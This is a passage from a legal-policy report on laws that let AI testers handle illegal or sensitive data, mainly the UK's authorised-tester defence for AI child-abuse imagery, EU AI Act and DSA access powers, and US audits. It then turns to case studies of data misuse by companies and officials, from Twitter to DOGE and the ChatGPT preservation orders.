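The government relied heavily on the charity's figures. Reports of AI-generated child abuse material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, published before the end of 2025. A later factsheet, the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%. The number of videos is alarming in itself, but the percentage is so large because the previous year's figure was only about 13.

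These figures show that the problem is growing but don't measure how much of it testing would prevent. The factsheet describes offenders who take an ordinary AI model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. A developer's tests before release may make this harder but cannot rule it out, and AISI accepts that such checks cannot fully prevent misuse. Testing should help more when the developer runs the product on its own computers and can fix the safeguards for every user at once.

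### How the defence would work

The government first planned a narrower power to test tools that generate child abuse images. In November 2025 it extended the power to extreme pornography, intimate images, and text such as advice on grooming children.

Section 111 covers "technology testing activities" with either of two purposes. One is to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, as with a program that police find on an offender's computer. The other is to test whether a technology can be used to create such material, as with an ordinary image generator or chatbot. The section also covers activities "in connection with" a test, which could include storing the results.

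Section 112 lists the offences to which ministers may provide a defence. There are separate lists for England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. The list for England and Wales covers these acts:

| Material | Acts to which a defence could apply |
|---|---|
| Indecent images of children | Making, distributing or possessing them; making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to generate them |
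| Instructions for abusing children | Possessing them |
| Extreme pornography, including strangulation | Possessing it and, for strangulation, publishing it |
| Intimate images of adults | Sharing them; creating fake ones or asking someone to create them |
| Other obscene or indecent material | Publishing it or sending it over a public network |

The Secretary of State (in British law, any senior minister with that title) decides whom to authorise. The government has named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as likely candidates, and AISI expects a "small number" of organisations. Ministers could also authorise officials in their own departments, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*.

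The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation or let the minister set them case by case. They may also allow the minister to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and to charge fees that cover the cost of running the scheme. The Act does not specify any conditions. AISI and the Home Office plan to design them with experts from industry, child protection, the police and universities. They want the conditions to prevent leaks, set limits on the tests and protect the wellbeing of the researchers who look at the results.

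The regulations could make it a criminal offence for an authorised tester to break a condition, with a fine as the maximum penalty. The Home Office argues in its memorandum that this option is needed because the material is so sensitive and the underlying offences so serious. Losing the defence may be a greater threat to testers, since making indecent images of children can lead to prison. Whether a tester who breaks a condition would lose the defence depends on how ministers write the regulations.

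Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, as well as any changes to the list of offences. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations, which the Home Office regards as essentially a contractual or regulatory matter. Members may therefore approve the scheme's rules without knowing which companies will use it.

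The Scottish Parliament has even less control, although it is responsible for much of the criminal law concerned. UK ministers must consult the Scottish government but do not need its consent. When a Scottish committee asked why, the UK government replied that separate powers could lead to different safeguards across the country and that requiring consent could cause delays. The committee notes in the Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* that the two parliaments could have achieved consistency by passing matching rules.

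Sections 111 and 112 have been in force since 29 June 2026. Section 72, which creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images, is still marked as not in force in the official text of the Act. But the older offences of making and possessing such images already apply to AI output. Until the regulations exist, a tester's legal position is much the same as before the Act.

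### Permission without a duty to test

The main criticism in the Lords was that the defence does not oblige anyone to test. In a debate on 2 March 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), Baroness Kidron, an independent member who campaigns for children's safety online, called it "permission, not obligation". The children's charity NSPCC had made the same point in November, according to The Decoder's *UK plans pre release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*.

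Kidron's Amendment 209 would have required online services, including providers of large language models, to assess the risk that someone could use them to create child abuse images. According to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* amendment paper, a company covered by the Online Safety Act would have had two working days to report a risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator. It would then have had to agree steps to reduce that risk, which Kidron wanted done within 14 days. Other companies would have answered to the National Crime Agency. An earlier version, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), proposed penalties of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

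Supporters of the amendment argued that the bill covered tools built for abuse but not general-purpose models that users can manipulate into producing the same images. They cited the chatbot Grok, which users had recently prompted to produce sexual images of real people. Hanson had objected in November that such a duty would put unmanageable burdens on Ofcom and the National Crime Agency and would duplicate existing law. Another member supported the aim but doubted the method, because companies would assess their own risks. He asked what standard they would have to meet and what would happen if an assessment was superficial.

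The Act as passed does not contain this duty. Section 248 instead allows ministers to extend duties under the Online Safety Act to AI services. They must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. Kidron said in March that officials had told her the government's policy covered only chatbots. The final wording covers any internet service that can generate AI content, but ministers may still choose to regulate only some kinds of service.

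Kidron was right that the defence does not make a company test its model if it would rather not know what the model can produce. But the duty she proposed would have been hard to fulfil without the defence, because a proper assessment might have required staff to risk prosecution. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has the opposite problem, because it requires testing without giving permission to use the necessary data.

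Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat, asked how the bill would keep up with the technology, according to Parallel Parliament. The defence is fairly well protected against becoming outdated because it applies to any technology, not just AI, and ministers can add offences to the list with Parliament's approval. But they cannot easily extend it to a different kind of danger, because the testing must concern the creation of material covered by a listed offence.

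### Naming the tester in advance

Britain's defence applies only after a minister has authorised the tester, whereas under Article 4a, the EU's bias exception, each company judges its own need for sensitive data.

Because testers must be authorised in advance, the government knows who holds the material. The minister can refuse to authorise an organisation with poor security, or withdraw its authorisation before anything leaks. The requirement also means that someone who collects abuse images cannot simply claim after his arrest that he was testing an AI model, as he could if the defence were open to anyone with a good purpose.

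The scheme's drawbacks are delay and exclusion. Companies could use Article 4a from the day it came into force. Section 111 has been in force for more than five months, but the British scheme does not appear to have authorised anyone yet. Once it opens, a university group or a small developer may find the fees and security conditions too demanding. The minister might also favour companies well connected to the government, and the Act does not require the government to publish its reasons for accepting or refusing an applicant.

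Those drawbacks are easier to accept when testing for illegal content than when testing for bias. A few specialist organisations could test the most widely used image generators, but thousands of employers and hospitals may need to check their own systems for bias, and a minister could not sensibly vet them all. The choice between individual permission and self-assessment for other safety tests on sensitive data therefore depends partly on how many organisations need to run them.

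### Data protection still applies

The British defence removes criminal liability only for the listed offences. None of those offences is in data protection law, so an authorised tester must still comply with the UK GDPR.

This makes no difference if the test produces an image of an invented person. But a fake intimate image of a recognisable woman is probably personal data about her, even though it is false, and it may count as data on her sex life. If so, the tester would need both a lawful basis and an exception, perhaps paragraph 10 of the British Schedule 1, on preventing unlawful acts. A ministerial authorisation would help show the substantial public interest that paragraph 10 requires, but it would not replace the exception.

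Ministers probably cannot solve this in the regulations, because section 111 lets them provide defences only to the listed offences. The ICO can fine an organisation for misusing personal data without prosecuting anyone, so a defence to a criminal charge would not protect it from a fine. The government plans to set up a group of experts to oversee security and prevent leaks, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025). Data protection law requires good security, but security alone does not make the use of the data lawful.

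The defence is only a partial model for a safety-testing exception. It shows that lawmakers are willing to permit acts that are normally serious crimes so that testers can check AI for harms other than bias. But the testers asked for permission to make AI produce illegal material, not for access to the private conversations of millions of users.

### The European Union and the United States

The EU's ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026. Part of the ban, Article 5(1)(bb), refers to defences in national law, so a tester's legal position may differ between member states.

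The AI Act generally does not apply to testing before a system goes on the market, so it is unlikely to be the main obstacle to such tests. National criminal law does apply. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse required member states to punish producing and possessing abuse material "without right", but its preamble allows them to provide a defence for scientific or similar purposes. A member state could therefore probably create a scheme like Britain's, though the AI Act does not create one.

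American law differs more fundamentally, mainly because the constitution protects free speech (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*). In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated sexual images of children that involved no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with narrower rules covering obscene images and computer-generated images indistinguishable from those of a real child. Images altered to show an identifiable child are also illegal.

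A tester cannot rely on the constitutional protection, because she does not know in advance what the model will produce. US federal law offers a defence to people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This defence covers only possession and would not help much with repeated testing. The United States does not appear to have a federal scheme for authorising testers.

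Tests for fake intimate images of adults carry less risk under US federal law. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images, so a company that keeps its test results private should not break that Act, although state laws may be stricter. A British authorisation would not protect an American developer in the United States. If the developer's London office tested a model for child abuse images with a minister's permission, staff in California who opened the results could still be prosecuted there.

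## Access for regulators and outside testers

Britain's scheme will let authorised testers produce illegal material, but it will not oblige an AI company to give them anything. Similarly, the GDPR's exceptions let an organisation use sensitive data that it already holds or can lawfully obtain, but they do not oblige anyone else to hand data over. A university might meet every legal condition for studying how a chatbot answers suicidal users and still have no access to the conversations.

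Regulators can often compel a company to hand over data, but receiving and reading sensitive data also counts as processing, so they need an exception too.

### What authorities may demand under the AI Act

The amended AI Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, gives public authorities four main powers to obtain information about AI systems and models.

| Power | Who may use it | What it covers | Does it reach users' conversations? |
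|---|---|---|---|
| Article 74 | National market surveillance authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | Documentation, data sets and, as a last resort, source code of high-risk systems | Only if the provider used them to develop the system |
| Article 77 | Bodies that protect fundamental rights | Documents about certain high-risk systems, and tests of them | Rarely |
| Article 91 | The European Commission | Documentation and other information about general-purpose models | Possibly |
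| Article 92 | The AI Office, which is part of the Commission | Evaluation of a general-purpose model | No |

**Data sets and source code.** Market surveillance authorities are the regulators that check whether products comply with EU rules. Under Article 74, the provider of a high-risk AI system must give them full access to its documentation and to the data sets it used to train, validate and test the system, as far as their tasks require. They may see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and the other material has proved insufficient. The data sets can contain personal data, such as the CVs used to train a recruitment system or the ethnicity labels from a bias test.

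Records of how people use a system after its release generally fall outside Article 74, because the Act defines testing data as data for evaluating a system before it goes on the market. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets authorities demand other data relevant to compliance, which might include such records. Article 74's rule on data sets also does not apply to most general-purpose chatbots, because they are not high-risk systems.

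The 2026 amendment put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as ChatGPT does. Under Article 75a, the Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to explain its AI system, and appoint outside experts and auditors. It can also order a company to keep data that may be needed to check compliance, which could include the conversations that preceded a user's death. An order to keep every user's conversations would probably be disproportionate, as the Data Retention Directive was.

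**Documents and tests for fundamental rights bodies.** Article 77 lets equality bodies and other public authorities that enforce fundamental rights obtain information about high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and policing. Since the amendment, they have had to request it from the market surveillance authority, which must provide it and, if necessary, get it from the provider or deployer. EDRi objects that this indirect route may cause delays and weaken independent oversight. It accepts that these bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so a data protection authority can still investigate a company under the GDPR.

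If the documents do not show whether a system has violated fundamental rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. Article 77 does not specify where the test data should come from. If the test requires data on people's ethnicity, the authorities probably cannot use Article 4a to process that data, because the article covers only providers and deployers.

**Information about general-purpose models.** Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation that the Act requires, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information can be fined.

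"Additional information" could include conversations. If a chatbot appeared to have contributed to a suicide, the Commission might need to read the conversation to judge whether the provider had dealt with the risk properly. The Commission could hardly justify asking for a million other conversations, because Article 78 allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data.

**Evaluations of general-purpose models.** Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this if the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can ask for the source code and for access to the model through an API. It can then test for dangerous knowledge with prepared questions, but it cannot measure how often real users encounter a failure,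 because this access does not include the provider's conversation logs.

### Which exception a regulator could use

An authority that received sensitive data under any of these powers would probably rely on the substantial public interest exception. The AI Office must follow a separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which contains a matching ban and exception. Article 78 of the AI Act supplies some of the necessary safeguards by limiting what authorities may request and requiring them to keep the data secure and delete them once they are no longer needed.

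The case for the exception is strongest under Article 74. The Act gives authorities full access to testing data and allows providers to include sensitive data in it, so the lawmakers must have expected authorities to see some. The case is weaker under Article 91, which does not mention personal data. A chatbot user who read that article could hardly foresee that an official might read her messages. The case has a similar weakness for tests under Article 77, which might need support from national law. Evaluations under Article 92 need no exception if the testers use only invented prompts.

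The Commission could ask a provider for a figure, such as how often its chatbot encouraged self-harm in the past month, instead of the conversations themselves. This would expose less private text to officials. But the provider would have to search its users' conversations to produce the figure, and neither Article 91 nor Article 4a clearly lets it use sensitive data for that search.

### Reusing data in a regulatory sandbox

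Article 59 of the AI Act lets participants in a regulatory sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. For example, a hospital could use past patients' scans to develop tumour-detection software under an authority's supervision. Recital 140 of the original Act presents this as an application of the substantial public interest exception, so the permission appears to cover sensitive data.

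The main conditions are these:

- The AI system must serve a substantial public interest in one of five areas: public safety and health; the environment; energy sustainability; transport and critical infrastructure; or public administration and services.
- The participant must need the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised, synthetic or other non-personal data must not be sufficient.
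- It must keep the data in a separate, protected environment, control who has access, monitor the risks and be able to stop the processing.
- The processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned or interfere with their data protection rights.
- The participant may share the original data only as data protection law allows, and may not share personal data created in the sandbox outside it.
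- It must delete the data when it leaves the sandbox or when the retention period ends.
- It must document the tests, and the authority must publish a short summary of the project.

These conditions provide more outside supervision than Article 4a, but they do not suit testing a general-purpose model, mainly because of the first two.

The first condition depends on the purpose of the AI system, not the purpose of the test. Preventing suicide is a matter of public health, but a company that builds a general-purpose chatbot is not developing it to protect public health. A separate program that detects suicidal users might meet this condition, but it would also have to meet the second, which refers to the requirements for high-risk systems. The duties for general-purpose models are in a different chapter, so the testing that Article 55 requires does not meet the second condition.

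A sandbox is also temporary, so it does not suit tests that a provider must repeat after each update. The provider could apply again for each major version, but the Act gives an authority up to three months to answer an application.

### Outside auditors and the rule against passing data on

Article 4a bars a company from sending sensitive data from a bias test to "other parties" or letting them access it. The Act does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether it includes an auditor hired by the developer.

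The GDPR suggests that "other parties" need not include every auditor, because it distinguishes a third party from a "processor", which handles personal data on a controller's behalf and follows its instructions. If "other parties" means third parties in this sense, a developer could hire an auditing firm as its processor and let it run the test under a duty of confidentiality. If the term also covers processors, it would include cloud companies, and a developer could not store the data on rented servers, a result lawmakers probably did not intend.

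However, the legislators could have used the GDPR's term "third party" and did not. They also prohibited any access by other parties, not just the transfer of data, and the CJEU interprets exceptions to the ban strictly. A cautious developer may therefore keep auditors away from the data until a court or official guidelines settle the question.

Even the more generous reading helps only auditors who follow the developer's instructions. An auditor who decides for herself which users to sample and what to look for would probably be a controller under the GDPR, and therefore a third party. So the more independent an auditor is, the less likely she is to get access. An independent auditor could not use Article 4a herself either, because she is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system.

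An auditor who cannot see the data can still test the system with invented prompts. She can also write the test software, have the developer run it on real data, and receive only the error rate for each group. The Dutch student-grant audit was similar in that the auditors received only totals from Statistics Netherlands. But Statistics Netherlands had no stake in the result, while a developer could leave out unfavourable records before running the software. The auditor might detect some manipulation by adding invented records with known errors, but she could not be sure that the sample of real users was complete.

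Users can also give their conversations to an auditor directly. The GDPR entitles them to a copy of their personal data, and they can explicitly consent to the auditor's use of it. Article 4a does not prevent this, because it restricts only data that a company processes under that article. The usual limits of consent and volunteer samples would still apply.

Auditors appointed by a public authority have a better claim to see sensitive data than auditors whom the developer chooses and pays. The rule against passing data on can hardly exclude market surveillance authorities from the test data of high-risk systems, since Article 74 expressly gives them access. An auditor whom the AI Office appoints under Article 75a can help it use these powers and has a duty of confidentiality under Article 78.

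Tests for harms other than bias fall outside Article 4a, including its rule on passing data to others, so the developer and the auditor would each need another exception.

### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give "vetted researchers" access to non-public data under Article 40(4). The researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to users' mental well-being, and the measures companies take against those risks. Article 40(12) separately covers data that are publicly accessible on the service.

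A national regulator, not the company, vets the researchers. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the company is established decides. Researchers can apply through their own country's coordinator, but it gives only a non-binding opinion. According to the law firm Matheson, most of the services concerned are established in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most cases.

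Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also explain why they need the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator approves, it sends the company a reasoned request and decides how the researchers will get access. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

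The scheme opened in late October 2025. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around the 2024 Romanian presidential election. They asked for posts, records of content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for moderators. They applied on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application about 80 working days later.

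The application failed five of seven criteria. The researchers had not proved that they qualified as vetted researchers, because they had submitted documents in a language that is not official in Ireland. They also had not adequately shown their independence from commercial interests, their security measures, their need for the data and time periods they requested, or how they would publish results without compromising data protection. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

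Two of the three team members had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, so less experienced applicants may find the procedure even harder. The language problem is a paperwork issue, but a team that wants internal records on millions of users should have to show that it can keep those records secure. One rejection is not enough evidence that the criteria are too strict.

By 19 May 2026, the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported the next day in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained access. It is unclear whether anyone has obtained it since. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is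 already using its access to investigate Google's AI-generated search summaries, but AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only a request for data.

The scheme will soon matter more for AI testing. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include giving vetted researchers access.

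The researchers may not be able to get the many ChatGPT conversations that involve no web search, because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they do not consider this settled. If it does not, a researcher studying ChatGPT's replies to suicidal users might have a right only to conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web.

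A coordinator's approval would help show that the project has a legitimate purpose and good security, but the researchers would still have to comply with the GDPR. If the data were sensitive, they would also need a GDPR exception, most obviously the one for scientific research.

Article 40 is a promising way to give independent scientists access to data, but it cannot replace routine safety testing. A company that sells security tests would probably fail the requirement to be independent of commercial interests. The procedure also takes 16 weeks before the company holding the data receives a request, which is too slow for most tests before release. At that stage, there are also no user conversations with a new model to share.

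The DSA also requires annual independent audits, but companies choose the auditors themselves, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission and the Irish regulator can demand data to check compliance. The two regulators may therefore see internal ChatGPT data before any outside researcher does.

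### Auditors and subpoenas in the United States

The United States has no general federal ban on using sensitive data. An AI company can often let an outside auditor read users' conversations if its contracts, privacy policy and state law allow it. But an auditor generally has no right to see those conversations unless the company agrees.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reports the deadline in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before knowing the standards.

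It is not publicly known whether these auditors will see users' conversations. The emphasis on internal controls suggests that they will mainly check whether companies follow their own safety procedures, which may require little more than test results and incident reports. The accord is voluntary, so it gives auditors no legal power to demand anything else.

A company that showed its auditors conversations from users in the EU would still have to comply with the GDPR. The accord could not support the substantial public interest exception because it is a voluntary American commitment.

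The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can compel companies to produce documents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

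It is also not publicly known whether the FTC has obtained users' conversations. Documents about a safety incident may well quote them, since a company can hardly investigate a chatbot's dangerous advice without reading it. But the FTC is investigating possible violations by particular companies, not testing models systematically. By demanding existing documents, it can learn of a dangerous failure only if the company has already noticed and recorded it.

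## How permitted access to sensitive data is abused

Anyone with lawful access to sensitive data can misuse them, including auditors and regulators. There are six main kinds of abuse:

- Reuse for another purpose: an organisation collects data for one reason and then uses them for something else. Function creep is the gradual form of this.
- A false safety label: a company describes ordinary product development as a safety test to get data it could not otherwise use.
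- Over-collection: the test is genuine, but the organisation takes more data than it needs.
- Leaks and insider misuse: someone with access handles the data carelessly or uses them for private ends, against the organisation's rules.
- Seizure: a government or a party to a lawsuit forces the organisation to keep the data or hand them over.
- Widening: lawmakers later extend the permission to uses that the original law excluded.

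Seizure and widening differ from the other kinds of abuse because the organisation may have followed the rules and the new use may be legal. People still lose the protection they relied on when they gave their data.

### Reuse: Twitter's security data

In 2013 Twitter began asking users for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts, for instance by sending a code when they logged in. This was lawful, and the security purpose was real. But according to the FTC, Twitter also let advertisers target particular people by matching these details with data the advertisers already held or had bought from brokers. More than 140 million users gave Twitter their details between 2014 and 2019 without knowing about this use.

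Twitter settled in 2022 for $150 million, or roughly one dollar per user. The settlement also required the company to tell users what it had done and to limit employees' access to personal data.

The safeguard was Twitter's own promise, and it failed even though a 2011 FTC order already forbade the company to misrepresent how it protected personal information. The Department of Justice alleged that Twitter had also falsely claimed to comply with the Privacy Shield, a transatlantic framework that barred companies from using data in ways incompatible with the purposes users had authorised. The 2011 order also required an outside assessment of Twitter's security programme every two years, but a programme that keeps hackers out can still allow the company's advertising department to use the data.

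The American authorities pursued Twitter for deceiving its users, not for reusing their phone numbers, so a company that had disclosed the advertising might have avoided action. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a lawful basis for each purpose, and mentioning the advertising in a privacy policy would not have been enough. Phone numbers are not sensitive data, but an AI developer that had collected conversations with depressed users for a test would be similarly tempted to reuse them for advertising, because advertisers might pay well to reach lonely or anxious people.

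### Safety and fairness as labels

In September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to let the AI company DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* describes the purpose as "clinical safety testing" of a system that became Streams, an app that warns staff of acute kidney injury. The records identified people treated in the previous five years.

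British law allowed the hospital to hire a company to process records on its instructions, but the hospital still needed a legal basis for each use. The ICO concluded in 2017 that the hospital had not adequately informed patients and that the processing was unlawful, according to The Irish Times' *UK health authority broke law in giving patient data to Google DeepMind*. DeepMind (2017) acknowledged that the ICO was not satisfied there was a legal basis for using patient data in testing. The main safeguard, a contract that kept the hospital in control of the data, did not help because the hospital had misjudged what it was allowed to do.

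The test did, however, have a real safety purpose. DeepMind said it was meant to ensure that the hospital could use the app safely, and the hospital later used the app. The case therefore shows that a genuine safety purpose does not make a test lawful.

The DeepMind case also shows how hard it is to separate testing from development, because DeepMind was testing a product that it was still building. Similarly, a chatbot developer could search conversations for dangerous replies and then use the same conversations to make its next model more engaging. An outsider who saw only "safety testing" in the company's records could not tell the two uses apart.

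A company can also label its use of personal data as work on fairness. In January 2019 IBM released a collection of nearly a million photographs from Flickr, with descriptions of the people in them. Fortune's *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reports that IBM presented the collection as a way to reduce bias in facial recognition. The photographers had published the pictures under licences that allowed reuse, but neither they nor the people shown had expressly agreed to this use.

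IBM said it had limited access to verified researchers and was using the collection of Flickr images for research, not commercial purposes, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). If so, the fairness purpose may have been sincere. The licence was the weak safeguard because it covered the photographer's copyright but didn't require the consent of the person in the picture.

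IBM did not rely on a legal exception for bias testing, so it did not abuse Article 4a or paragraph 8 of the British Schedule 1. The sources discussed here contain no documented abuse of either provision, but that is weak evidence that the provisions are safe. Article 4a has been in force only since July 2026, and neither provision requires organisations to announce their tests, so abuse could easily go unnoticed.

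### Collecting more than the test needs

The Royal Free case also involved over-collection. The ICO was not persuaded that the hospital had properly considered whether it needed so many records to test the app.

A rough calculation suggests that it did not. Suppose that the app missed 5% of kidney injuries and that the testers wanted to measure this rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. They would need about this many patients with the injury:

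n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

If one patient in 20 had the injury, a random sample of about 36,500 records, just over 2% of the 1.6 million that DeepMind received, would have contained enough cases to test the app. The hospital could justify giving the finished app access to all records on the grounds that it had to work for any patient who arrived, but this reason does not apply to the test.

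Officials can also collect more data than they need. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to modernise federal technology and required agencies to give it full access to their unclassified records. At the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, the appointment form for one DOGE team member included a request for access to "all SSA systems", according to the court opinion on FindLaw. The government's lawyer acknowledged that the agency had given DOGE access to a "massive amount" of records.

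The Privacy Act of 1974 allows federal employees to see personal records that they need for their duties. The Social Security Administration (SSA) argued that the team needed the records to modernise systems and detect fraud. The need-to-know rule was the right safeguard, but SSA's leaders decided for themselves what the team needed. Career officials who opposed the access resigned, and a new acting head granted it.

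### Insiders at the Social Security Administration

Two unions and an association of retirees sued, and in March 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander temporarily blocked DOGE's access. She found that the access probably violated the Privacy Act, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks DOGE access to sensitive Social Security Administration systems*. SSA officials had assured the court that team members had completed privacy training, had agreed to follow the agency's rules and were working on systems that tracked all access.

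In January 2026 the government corrected its account in a notice to the court, which the plaintiffs' lawyer Swift (2026) forwarded to the appeal court. It disclosed the following:

- For ten days in March 2025, team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside server that SSA had not approved. SSA could not establish what they had shared or whether it was still there.
- One member sent an encrypted file, probably containing the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, to the Department of Homeland Security, with copies to a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE employee at another department. It is unclear whether either of them had the password.
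- One member searched personal records on 24 March, four days after the judge's order.
- On the same day, a member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. SSA had seen no evidence that the group received its data.

SSA learned of the agreement about eight months later, during an unrelated review. Its access records eventually revealed the searches made after the order, but nobody had checked them in time, and the records could not show what happened to data on an outside server. Training and signed undertakings did not stop people who were prepared to ignore them.

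The courts have not finally decided whether the access was lawful. After her first order, Hollander issued a longer-lasting injunction in April 2025, and the Supreme Court suspended it in June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. A federal appeal court lifted the injunction in April 2026 because damages or a later order might still repair the harm. Six of its judges would have kept the injunction, and their opinion called the team members "rogue actors".

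The appeal court nevertheless held that unauthorised access is an injury even if nobody misuses or publishes the data. The extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026) compare such access to going through someone's wallet. The CJEU takes a similar view of sensitive data.

Outside auditors could not fully reconstruct what happened at other agencies either. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, published *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected*. Four agencies reported that their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but did not supply enough information to show how far the access went. Two others did not answer questions about which systems the teams could use. An auditor that depends on the audited body for records may therefore learn little,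 even with the backing of Congress.

### Seizure by litigants: ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. In 2025 a New York court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased, because the New York Times and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement. American courts can order a party to preserve possible evidence, even if it concerns people uninvolved in the dispute.

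OpenAI's general duty to keep saving new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain. The exception implies that OpenAI had been saving European conversations until then. The publishers also won a requirement that OpenAI continue preserving data from accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever the users were.

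In January 2026 a judge upheld orders that OpenAI give the news outlets suing it 20 million conversations from its ordinary records, with identifying details removed. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) notes that the company holds tens of billions. The judge found that the court had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Someone may still be able to recognise who wrote the conversations after names are removed, as with other long conversations.

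The publishers needed to know whether ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and conversations are obvious evidence, so it would be unfair to call their request an abuse in the ordinary sense. OpenAI also said that only a small legal and security team could access the saved data. But for several months, users who relied on deletion as a safeguard lost it through no choice of their own.

Not storing the data at all did work. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never keeps their prompts or its answers. This is not an option for most tests on real conversations, because someone must store a sample at least briefly.

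Deleting data can also create legal trouble. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. The allegations suggest why a deletion deadline set by law is better than a company's own policy. A developer that deletes test data because the law requires it can more easily show that it was not trying to destroy evidence.

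### Seizure and widening: the American census

The 1940 census is the most serious of these cases because it shows how a government can remove a legal protection after people have handed over their data. A 1929 law allowed only sworn census employees to examine individual answers and forbade using the information "to the detriment" of the people it concerned.

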